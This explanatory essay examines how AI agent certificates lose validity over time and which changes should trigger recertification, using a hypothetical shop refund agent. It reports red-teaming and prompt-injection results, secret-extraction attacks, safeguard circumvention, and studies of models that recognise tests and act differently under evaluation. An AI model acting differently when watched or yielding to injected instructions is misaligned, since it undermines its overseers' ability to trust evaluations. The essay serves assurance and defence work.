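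None of these experiments followed one agent through months of real use. They measure how much an attacker gains by adapting, but not how quickly real fraudsters would adapt. A shop that refunds at most €200 at a time may attract less effort than a bank. But if the certifier relied on a fixed list of attacks, the agent may always have been less resistant than its pass implied, and the shop will find out only when someone starts adapting their attacks.

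Defences are improving too. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried, but between model generations the time they needed to find a general way past a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours, roughly 40-fold. A shop benefits from this only if it upgrades, because an unchanged agent keeps its old defences while attackers go on learning.

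How vulnerable an agent is at the start depends heavily on its model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published attack success rates ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Even at 2.3%, an attacker who made thirty independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

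The shop's certificate covers two promises, and attackers threaten one more than the other. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for keeping a secret against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary application code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret with their default safety settings on.

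The €200 limit is a check of the same kind, so the evidence for that part of the certificate should last as long as the code does. The evidence for the promise to refund only orders that exist will last as long only if the code looks up the order before it releases the money. If the shop leaves that judgement to the model, this part of the certificate will go stale much sooner.

### Abilities that testers failed to find

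A certificate for a model might include a finding that it lacks some dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without help. But the testers have only shown that they didn't get the model to do it with the methods, time and budget they had. Someone else may later succeed with a better method, which would show that the finding is wrong even though the model hasn't changed. A finding that the model has the ability is much less likely to go stale, because a frozen model that has broken into a network once can still do it next year.

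The *GDPevo* results described earlier give a rough idea of how much better use of the same model can add. The best method for learning from past work raised GPT-5.5's score on one small group of business tasks by more than half, so an assessor who had tested only the plain version would have reported a much lower score. None of those tasks was dangerous, but there is no obvious reason why scores on harmful tasks could not rise in the same way.

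The token limit for each attempt also matters. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens on a set of hacking tasks so that it could compare them fairly, and warned that this limit understates what they can do. In other experiments AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it expected larger budgets and more elaborate harnesses to improve results further, especially for recent models. A finding made under the lower limit therefore applies to an attacker with little to spend, and it becomes less reassuring as computing gets cheaper.

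In the same round of tests, scores jumped when AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a month after the model's launch and under the same product name. The newer version completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Because the model had changed, the jump belongs with the model updates in the previous section and can't count as a gain from better use.

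The 3 in 10 figure still suggests how easily testers can miss an ability. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, a tester who makes three attempts will see no success about a third of the time and may report that the model can't do the task. A later tester who gives the same model twenty attempts would almost certainly find the ability.

The refund agent's report might contain a modest finding of this kind, for example that the agent can't be led to piece together a customer's home address from order look-ups. If the look-up tool never returns addresses, the finding rests on the tool's design and will last. If the tool does return them and the testers failed to get the agent to reveal them, the finding will last only until a more inventive tester succeeds.

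### When the test itself is out of date

A test can also lose its value as it ages, for example because its questions leak. Providers train new models on vast amounts of text, which can include a published test and its answers. Suppose a successor to the shop's model would get 80% of 200 test questions right without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 50 of them. It will score 85%, and a certifier with a pass mark of 83% will approve it.

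Leaked test questions can't help the frozen refund agent, because its model has already finished training. They become a problem at renewal if the shop has moved to a newer model, which may have trained on them, and the certifier reuses the old questions.

Tests also stop being hard enough. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May 2026 was the first model to clear all of the institute's attack simulations, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the harder one, so its scores can still rise, but the simulations can no longer show that the model is unable to finish them, and they put no upper limit on what else it can do. Shah reports the same problem with AISI's shorter tasks, where success rates are so high that the margin of error on a model's ability extends far upwards. Similarly,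 if the refund agent resists every staged fraud, a reader can't tell whether it only just resisted them or would have resisted far better ones.

The most awkward problem is that models can notice when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports a UK government test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. The model may not have been sure, and considering the possibility need not have affected its behaviour.

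Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts. The 29%, 43% and 96% come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

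Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the reverse of the worry that a model will behave well for the examiner and badly afterwards. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested.

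The results depended on what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it concerned respect for warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because it took the genuine warning for a planted trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate considerably, and naming the wrong one lowered it considerably. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the experiment suggests that it would be hard to correct for the problem by marking every score down a little, because when a model recognises a test, its score can be either too high or too low.

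OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and invented data, so a test setting that one generation took for real may look artificial to the next. OpenAI also found that models with better scores on the warnings test tended to behave better in real use, so the test could still rank models even when its percentages were inaccurate.

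A frozen agent's certificate can lose value if researchers discover, months later, that models of its generation could tell the staged complaints used to test it from real ones. The evidence was just as weak when the certificate was issued, since a frozen agent doesn't become better at recognising tests, but readers of the certificate didn't know that.

### Running the same test again

When the year is up, the certifier could rerun last year's staged frauds and issue a new certificate. An unchanged agent will probably pass again. If it passed the first time because the test missed its weakness, it will pass again for the same reason, so the repeat hardly helps to distinguish sound agents from those with untested weaknesses.

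Suppose again that 70% of agents like the shop's respect their refund limit. If a fresh test passes 95% of the sound agents and 9% of the unsound ones, a pass raises a reader's confidence from 70% to 96%. Now suppose the test has been in circulation for a year and developers have adjusted their agents to its contents, so that 80% of the unsound ones pass as well. A pass then raises confidence to only 73%. The two certificates would look the same except for their dates, but the more recent one would deserve less trust.

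An old test is still useful for detecting changes. If the refund agent passed last year and fails the same test today, something has probably changed, perhaps a model that the provider altered without saying so. OpenAI uses fixed tests this way, to catch the return of known faults. But repeating a test can't show that the agent withstands tricks invented since the test was written. The certifier needs new attacks for that, and a buyer could judge the difference more easily if the certificate stated both when the certifier ran the test and when someone last revised it.

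## Is the passage of time a good reason to withdraw trust?

Software doesn't wear out the way a kettle's seals do. The file that holds a model will be the same in ten years, and the line of code that limits the refund agent to €200 doesn't weaken with use. If the shop's certificate expires on 1 December, the shop's insurer is supposed to trust the agent less the next morning, even if nothing about the agent has changed.

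The best argument for an expiry date is that the more time has passed since the last test, the more likely it is that something has changed without anyone noticing. A provider may alter a model under the same name, or fraudsters may find a story that fools the agent. If the shop could see each of these changes as it happened, it could retest the agent then and would not need an expiry date.

### A simple model of decay

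Suppose unnoticed changes that make the certified claim false occur at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per month. Such a change could be a new trick among fraudsters or a new model. The chance that the claim still holds after t months is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If λ is 0.1, or a little over one such change a year, the claim has a 90% chance of holding through the first month. If it does, it has the same chance of holding through the second, and so on. The chance that it still holds after a year is 30%.

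Suppose also that a broken claim stays broken until the next check, when the certifier finds the fault and the shop repairs it. If checks are T months apart, the certificate is invalid, on average, for a fraction 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) of the time. With λ at 0.1 per month, that is 42% with yearly checks and 14% with quarterly ones.

Triggers reduce the number of changes that go unnoticed. If they catch 80% of changes as they happen, and the shop immediately retests and repairs the agent, λ falls to 0.02. With yearly checks, the certificate is then invalid 11% of the time.

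| Time between checks | Share of time invalid, no triggers | Share of time invalid, triggers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 42% | 11% |
| 3 months | 14% | 3% |
| 1 month | 5% | 1% |

In this example, yearly checks with good triggers do slightly better than quarterly checks without them. But the date is still necessary, because the changes the triggers miss add up. With the same triggers and no date, the chance that the claim still holds would be back down to 30% after five years. The date can be later when the triggers are better.

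All these figures depend on λ, and 0.1 is only an assumption. The model is also pessimistic, because it counts only changes that make the claim false. Many changes mean only that the old tests no longer apply, and a reader should then fall back on what they would believe about any similar agent. If λ counts these milder changes, the earlier figures of 96% confidence with a good certificate and 70% for similar agents in general give 78% confidence after a year.

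Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, similarly argue that without renewal, confidence in a decision drifts towards the level it would have with no evidence. In their exponential formula, confidence falls to zero instead, but they offer the formula only as an illustration and warn that in practice confidence often drops in jumps.

### Permissions that shrink with age

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) applies exponential decay to the test scores of agents that handle money. Testers score each agent from 0 to 1 on how well it obeys constraints, resists fabricated information and adjusts its behaviour when challenged on ethical questions. The lowest score determines the agent's tier, and each tier has a budget ceiling. After certification, the scheme multiplies the scores by e^(−λt), so an agent that isn't retested gradually drops to lower tiers.

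If a tier requires a score of 0.6 and λ is 0.1 a month, an agent whose weakest score was 0.9 would stay in the tier for about four months, and one whose weakest score was 0.7 would stay for less than seven weeks. This is attractive because a strong pass lasts longer than a narrow one, and an agent can lose some permissions without losing them all.

Exponential decay is fastest at first and then slows, but Baxi describes it as slow at first and then accelerating. With λ at 0.1 a month, a perfect score loses 9.5 percentage points in the first month and only 3.2 in the twelfth. λ would have to rise with the certificate's age to produce the curve Baxi describes. That might suit an agent whose attackers learn faster over time, but it would need a different formula.

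The scheme also includes random audits. At each time step, the chance of an audit is 1 − e^(−μs), where s is the time since the last audit and μ is higher for higher tiers. An agent that fails drops to a lower tier immediately. Random audits have an advantage over a fixed date because the owner can't prepare for them. However, Baxi doesn't say how long a time step is, and this greatly affects how soon an audit is likely. With μ at 0.1 a month, an agent will more likely than not have been audited by the fourth month if the time step is a month, or within about three weeks if it is a day.

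Baxi never estimates λ and acknowledges that the scheme still needs empirical validation. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) suggests a value for a similar formula, which rates the add-on skills that agents can install. Its default is 0.01 a day, which halves trust in 69 days. The paper justifies this by noting that open-source packages are more likely to contain unpatched flaws after three to six months without maintenance, which is a plausibility check, not an estimate. The formula also measures time from the developer's last update to the skill, but for the refund agent's certificate, an update would usually be a reason to trust the old evidence less.

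### What is known about the rate

One cause of decay is that hosted models change without notice, and there is some evidence on how often this happens. Chauvin and colleagues monitored services hourly and detected 37 likely changes in 42.8 years of combined observation. That is 0.86 changes per service per year, or about 0.07 a month, which is close to the assumed 0.1. The rate varied widely between providers. Services at Fireworks changed 2.2 times a year on average, while those at OpenAI showed no changes in 6.9 years of combined observation.

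Chauvin and colleagues used their later method, which needs only a model's replies, to monitor 53 services for 23 days, and found lasting changes on 8. That is about 2.4 changes per service per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. In one case, the hosting company had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Neither rate can simply be used as λ, because some of the changes would not affect a certified claim, and the counts leave out changes to an agent's tools, instructions, customers and attackers.

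The rate also depends on how precise the claim is. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to act as investors and judge identical business pitches from founders with different names and universities. A date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 showed a significantly different pattern of bias in September 2026 than it had a year earlier, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini's software didn't record which model version replied in 2025, so the comparison depends on whether the saved code requested the right one. Every model in the study, from five providers, favoured these founders overall in every round. A certificate stating that such models favour founders from elite universities would therefore have stayed true for the whole year, but one stating the size of that preference would not.

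Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, come closest to measuring decay in a working agent. They studied an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, in batches about two weeks apart, and Zhang and Esposito compared the scores with the firm's log of changes. They calculated that the firm could stop evaluating for about five weeks, with a plausible range of 1 to 21, before its uncertainty about the agent grew as large as the effect of its biggest update.

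The agent's overall score moved in a few steps. One came with an update in April and another around two updates in late July, but the log contained no explanation for a third, in late May. Apart from those steps, the data are consistent with an agent that didn't change. This fits the simple model, in which each claim stops being true at a single moment and only the average over many agents falls smoothly. The agent's score also rose over the period, so the firm's old evidence was losing value while the agent was improving.

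The five-week figure is still not an estimate of λ, because it measures uncertainty about a score, not how often a claim becomes false. In the same study, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's total improvement of 0.53. When the stricter reviewer joined partway through, the raw scores stopped showing any improvement. A certifier who uses different testers at renewal could therefore mistake stricter scoring for a decline in the agent's performance.

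A single λ for all agents is probably wrong too. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the published descriptions of tools that agents can connect to. Of 18,748 tool servers, 75.2% had no recorded change in 89 days, while the 1% with the most changes accounted for 26.7% of the total. A tool's behavior can change while its description stays the same, so many of the servers with no recorded change may have changed too.

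If agents are similarly uneven, the model's results are quite different. Suppose a quarter of agents have a λ of 0.4 a month and the rest never change. The average is still 0.1, but after a year 75% of certificates are still valid instead of 30%. With yearly checks, certificates are invalid 20% of the time instead of 42%.

### Other reasons for a date

A trigger can end a certificate only if someone knows about a change and recognises that it matters. An expiry date avoids this dependence by ending the certificate unless the holder proves the claim again. This is useful because the shop knows the most about its agent but has the least reason to report a change that would require a retest.

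Triggers can also put the burden of proof on the holder. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools that requires the applicant to show that a change doesn't matter. The paper proposes that AI governance documents should list the events that end their validity, set a time limit that applies even if none of those events occurs, and name who must start revalidation.

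Expiry dates also let certifiers apply newer standards to systems they have already certified. Without an expiry date, the shop could still show customers its 2026 certificate in 2029, alongside a competitor that had passed a much harder test. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which proposes limiting online platforms' right to turn away certified agents, recommends periodic review for this reason, along with intervention when something goes wrong.

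Withdrawing a certificate can be slow. *Delegation Rights* would require evidence before a platform could suspend a certified agent. In disputed or fixable cases, the agent's side would also get notice, a chance to repair the problem and an appeal. These protections are sensible, but an agent might keep paying out bad refunds while the parties argue. A certificate can expire without anyone having to prove that the holder did something wrong.

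Facchini argues against fixed intervals and would tie new audits to changes in the model, which providers would have to announce. At present they don't have to, and Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. In both cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, the provider promised six months and gave three. A provider may also change how it runs an otherwise unchanged model without announcing it. Until providers give reliable notice, Facchini's findings are a good argument for keeping an expiry date as well.

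*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a certificate with both kinds of limit. It has a maximum age, and a digital signature ties it to the exact code, the model version and a formal description of the business's terms and rules. Changing any of these voids the certificate. That seems too strict, since even correcting a spelling mistake in the code would void it. A change that the provider made to the model under the same version name would not void it, but the maximum age would at least limit how long such a change could go unnoticed.

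### Arguments against a date

An expiry date ends trust abruptly at an arbitrary point. In the simple model, the chance that the claim still holds falls by about a tenth of a percentage point on the day the certificate expires, about as much as it did the day before. An insurer that cancelled the shop's cover that morning would be acting on almost no new information.

An expiry date can also give false comfort before it arrives. With λ at 0.1, the claim has only an even chance of still holding after seven months, but the certificate looks the same as it did on the first day. People may read "valid until 1 December" as a promise that the agent will be fine until then. They would learn more from the date of the last test.

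More frequent expiry dates also have drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses these for the permissions people give agents. Asking for approval too often tires people and leads them to give broad permissions that they never have to renew, while asking too rarely leaves old permissions in force. Certifiers and their clients could similarly tire and start treating renewal as paperwork, a risk that also came up with passwords and web certificates.

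### Does a good record count?

If the refund agent has handled a year of complaints without a wrong payment, the shop may object that trust in it should have gone up. This is the most serious argument against an expiry date, and it is correct under some conditions.

Suppose the claim is that the agent pays out wrongly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If its true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and cases were independent, it would have only a 5% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error. At 1,000 complaints a month, three months without an error would therefore be good evidence that the rate is lower. Showing in the same way that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 error-free cases, or 25 years.

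Somebody also has to notice the errors. Zhang and Esposito checked their reviewers' scores against support tickets. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which agreed with the improvement the reviewers saw, although Zhang and Esposito caution that only some applicants who experience a failure will complain. The shop has a worse problem, because a customer who gets a refund they weren't due has no reason to complain. Its clean record would count as evidence only if someone had checked the refunds against real orders.

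The cases must also be hard enough. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that software may run without failure because all the inputs were easy or the test cases never reached the situations in which it fails. For example, perhaps no competent fraudster has tried the shop yet. Baxi similarly objects to reputation scores because an agent with high ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones.

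It is also doubtful that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a safety system for a nuclear power plant and finds that assuming independence can make such assessments extremely optimistic. For the shop, 3,000 nearly identical complaints about late parcels would provide far less evidence than 3,000 varied ones.

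Even a record that meets these conditions describes only the system that produced it. If the shop changes its model, the record of the €200 limit still counts as long as the same code enforces the limit. But if the model judges which orders are genuine, the record of refunding only genuine orders should mostly start again, because a new model may judge differently.

It is less obvious what to do when the agent makes a mistake and the shop fixes it. The shop might restart its count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume the fix changed nothing.

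Suppose the refund agent makes its first error in its 1,000th case. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence as before, it would need 3,000 more error-free cases if the count restarted, but about 3,700 if the failure stayed in the record. If the error came in the 2,500th case instead, restarting would still require 3,000 more, while keeping the whole record would require only about 2,200, at least in this simple calculation. A careful certifier could ask for whichever number was higher.

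A good record can also justify waiting longer before the next check. In the earlier example, where a quarter of agents change often and the rest never do, an agent whose claim still holds after three months has a 91% chance of being one of the stable ones, up from 75%. But the certifier can raise its estimate only if it tests the agent and finds that the claim still holds.

### Checking each part as often as it changes

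Brundage and colleagues combine dates with triggers and continuous monitoring. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. No practical expiry date could solve that problem. If the refund agent's claim became false once a month on average, its certificate would be invalid 92% of the time with yearly checks and 37% of the time with monthly checks.

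They would therefore tie a certificate to stated conditions and have auditors check each element about as often as it changes. Training runs, new releases and serious incidents could each prompt a review, in addition to the scheduled reviews and continuous monitoring. For the shop, the certifier might interview managers once a year and retest the agent whenever the model changed, while a program compared every refund with the order records.

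Besides the speed of change, Brundage and colleagues would consider how much a change affects risk, how uncertain the auditors are and how much assurance the audit is meant to give. The shop's refund tool may change less often than its greeting to customers, but it deserves closer attention because it pays out money.

The proposal depends on knowing which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid overreacting to small changes, but they admit that AI auditors have no agreed threshold for recertification, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for deciding when an error is material. Software can't downgrade a certificate until someone has defined which changes should trigger a downgrade. An expiry date works without that definition, which is a practical reason to keep one for now.

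## Which changes should end a certificate before its date?

The shop's certifier needed two weeks to test the refund agent. If every change voided the certificate, a shop that edited the agent's instructions once a week would never hold a valid one, because each edit would arrive before the certifier finished testing the previous one. If the shop decided which changes mattered instead, it would have good reason to call most of them minor, because it pays for the retests and would be without a certificate while they ran.

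Regulators and researchers have tried several ways to draw the line between these extremes. Their rules cover hiring software, medical devices, aviation tools and bank agents, so applying them to the refund agent takes some interpretation.

### Four tests for a change that matters

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that the system meets these requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment. Under a deal reached in May 2026, the rules will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but a private certifier could still use the Act's test for changes.

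The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when the provider makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that Article 3(23) defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The European Commission's *Article 43*, the official text of the reassessment rule, applies it even when the current user keeps using the modified system. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

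The Act is not entirely clear about whether a change must actually affect compliance to count. The definition says it must, but Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to a change that "may affect the compliance" of the system. Switching to a new model obviously may affect compliance, but only a test can show whether it has. Under the recital's wording, a provider would have to reassess the system after any such switch, whereas the definition would let it run its own tests, find nothing wrong and carry on.

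The word "foreseen" also gives providers some control over the outcome. Schnurr points out that they can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, since a broad one leaves fewer changes that require another. Most providers will also judge their own changes. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that for most uses listed as high-risk, including hiring and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body (an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products).

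The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices settle the question before they make a change. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, with its application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then carry out the planned changes "without necessitating additional marketing submissions". FDA's ordinary rules on modifications apply to any change the plan doesn't describe.

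In a 2024 draft for all medical devices, which the law firm King & Spalding quotes, FDA advised that a plan "should include only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". This limit is useful because a maker could otherwise list every change it might ever want. The maker must also commit to a test before it knows how the changed device will perform.

Aviation's DO-330 standard covers software tools used to certify aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes how the standard treats three situations. If the tool, its requirements and its operating environment all stay the same, the tool remains qualified. If only the environment changes, the applicant has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, it needs requalification, but an impact analysis determines how much of the old evidence still counts. The outcome depends on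 "whether the change affects the relationship between tool outputs and certification objectives", not on how large the change appears.

For the shop, the test is whether a change could affect which refunds the agent pays. A one-line edit that let the agent skip the order look-up would matter, but a redesign of the whole chat window would not. This is probably the most sensible of the four tests, but it is hard to apply to a language model because engineers can't reliably trace the effect of an edit through a model, as they often can through ordinary code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* concedes that aviation's methods don't work for AI systems as a whole, and applies the test only to the written documents that govern them.

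*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent that a bank or similar firm uses. This profile records how much the agent does on its own, where it operates, what kinds of action it may take and which controls contain it. It also has a machine-readable list of changes that void it, including a new area of use, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control, new ways of delegating work to other agents, and "a model or harness change that can alter tested behavior".

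The last item could cover almost any edit to an agent's instructions, so someone still has to judge which edits count. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question which changes need a full evaluation and which need only a limited retest. They also suggest having a profile lapse by default after a set number of days unless someone confirms it with fresh information.

### Matching the retest to the risk

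When a change clearly matters, the certifier still has to decide how much to retest. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, proposes a risk score for agents in drug development that determines how deeply to validate an agent and what should trigger revalidation. An assessor rates the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiplies the rating by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard they are to reconstruct afterwards and how much they could affect patients. In other industries, the last factor can represent a different kind of harm.

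The refund agent carries out approved actions within set limits, which rates a 7. Suppose its payments are hard to reverse (1.5), its log makes them easy to reconstruct (1.0), and a wrong refund does modest financial harm (1.25). Multiplying these gives a score of 13.1, in the "high" band (10 to 20). If raising the refund limit to €2,000 increased the harm factor to 1.5, the score would be 15.8, so the agent would stay in the same band and need the same depth of testing.

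Burugupalli and colleagues also tried a version with smaller differences between the factors. In that version, raising the limit would take the agent from 9.6 to 10.9, which moves it from "moderate" to "high". Three of their four examples dropped a band in this version. They describe the numbers as illustrative, and a certifier would need better evidence for them before using the score to decide whether a change requires more testing.

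VITAL calls for revalidation after material changes to models, instructions, tools, permissions, data or intended use, but it doesn't give a general definition of "material". Burugupalli and colleagues propose a good way to check whether assessors can identify material changes. Assessors would apply the framework before and after deliberate changes, without knowing which ones should affect the risk. This would show how often they miss an important change and how often they demand a retest for a trivial one.

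### Seven changes to the refund agent

The table sorts seven events by how the certifier should respond. "No action" means the shop records the change and keeps its certificate. A targeted retest repeats only the tests the event calls into question. In a full revalidation, the certifier tests the whole claim again with new attacks, and the certificate doesn't cover the changed agent until the agent passes.

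| Event | Response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded greeting | No action | Fixed text shown before the model replies can't affect a refund |
| New language | Targeted retest | Testers have only tried to defraud the agent in English |
| Serious incident | Targeted retest, or full revalidation if nobody finds the cause | The claim may already be false |
| New model version | Full revalidation | Nobody can reliably predict which behaviours will change |
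| Limit raised from €200 to €2,000 | Full revalidation | The claim itself changes, and larger sums attract better fraudsters |
| New payment tool | Full revalidation | Money can leave by a route that nobody has tested |
| Persistent memory switched on | Full revalidation | The agent can keep changing after the test |

The greeting needs no action only if ordinary code displays it. If it is part of the model's instructions, the shop should at least run a short automatic test, since any wording there might affect the model's replies.

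Raising the limit is the smallest of the seven edits, because it adds one zero to the control code. The certifier could confirm in minutes that the code enforces the new limit. But complaints worth between €200 and €2,000 used to go to an employee, so the testers have no evidence about how the agent decides them alone.

The danger of a new payment tool depends on what it can do. Suppose the old tool returned money only to the card that had paid for the order, while the new one can send it to any bank account. A fraudster who persuades the agent to refund a stranger's order can now collect the money, which the old tool would have returned to the stranger. The certified claim covers only the size of refunds and whether orders exist, so the certifier should add a claim about who receives the money.

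Once the agent keeps notes between complaints, a fraudster could plant a false note in one conversation, such as that the shop no longer asks for order numbers, and exploit it in another. Tests that start each conversation afresh would miss this weakness, so the certifier has to test sequences of conversations and check what the agent is allowed to store.

A serious incident is different because it can happen even when nothing about the agent has changed. Suppose the agent pays 25 refunds of €200 overnight for orders that don't exist. The certifier should suspend the refund part of the certificate immediately. Once the shop has found and repaired the cause, the certifier should test the repair and check for similar weaknesses. If nobody can find the cause, the certifier can't know which tests would be enough and has to start the certification again.

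### Where the rules disagree

The four sets of rules differ most in how they would treat this incident. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification and DO-330's list of situations both apply only after a change, so neither would cover an unchanged agent that had failed badly. The AI Act deals with such failures through separate duties to monitor systems in use. Under the proposal by Hsu and colleagues, the agent's claim stops holding as soon as the agent operates outside its stated limits, even if nobody has changed it.

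They would also treat a new language differently. Hsu and colleagues count the customer population as part of an agent's area of use, so adding French-speaking customers could void its profile. Under DO-330, the shop could try to show that the new environment was equivalent to the old one. The AI Act is harder to apply, because the agent would serve the same purpose for more people. Schnurr finds a similar case ambiguous, in which a retailer extends a hiring tool from entry-level jobs to all its jobs.

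Hsu and colleagues would require a separate assessment for the higher refund limit because the controls are looser. DO-330 would probably lead to the same result, since a refund limit is presumably one of the tool's operating requirements. Under the AI Act, the purpose would not change, so the shop could argue about whether the new limit affected compliance. In Schnurr's closest example, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score at which a hiring tool shortlists candidates. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk may change, and it is unclear whether this counts as a substantial modification.

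Whether a new model version should end the certificate depends largely on what the shop agreed beforehand. An FDA-style plan could allow the switch, as could an AI Act assessment that had covered it in advance. Hsu and colleagues would suspend the profile until someone had retested the agent. If the first assessment covered the notes and set limits on them, the AI Act might not require another when the shop switched memory on, but Hsu and colleagues would probably treat this as a change to the harness that voids the profile.

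### A plan for the next model

New model versions arrive so often that fully revalidating each one would be a heavy burden. A change plan agreed in advance can reduce the work to a targeted retest. The FDA's version contains a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The shop and its certifier could adapt it as follows.

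They first write down the permitted change. The shop may replace the model with a newer dated version from the same provider, while the tools, instructions, refund limit and language stay the same. Permission to use "any suitable model" would be too vague for anyone to assess in advance. They also list what might go wrong, such as the new model accepting a screenshot as proof of an order, and make sure the tests cover it.

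Next they agree on the test. The certifier could keep a set of 300 staged frauds, hidden from the shop, and replace part of it regularly. The set should include both old cases and recently invented tricks. The test also has to cover any other software that depends on the agent's output. Schnurr describes a hospital where a routine update, covered by a pre-declared plan, changes the risk scores that one system gives patients. Another vendor's ward alarm uses those scores to set its thresholds, so it may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, if the shop's fraud filter reads the agent's reasons for each refund, a model that words them differently could cause the filter to make mistakes.

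The certifier has to fix the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Suppose the plan allows no wrong refunds in 300 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing. But the plan would also reject a much better model, one that fails once in 1,000 attempts, about a quarter of the time. The certifier can make the test fairer by making it longer. Allowing one failure in 473 attempts would be just as strict with the worse model and would pass the better one 92% of the time.

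The plan also needs a rollback, a way to return to the old version if the new one works badly. The controls Hsu and colleagues suggest include rollback and gradual introduction. The shop could send a tenth of complaints to the new model for two weeks and switch back if a program found any refund without a matching order. This works only while the provider still offers the old model, so the shop should start switching well before the retirement date. If the old model is gone, the shop can send every refund to an employee instead. Neither measure recovers money the agent has already paid out.

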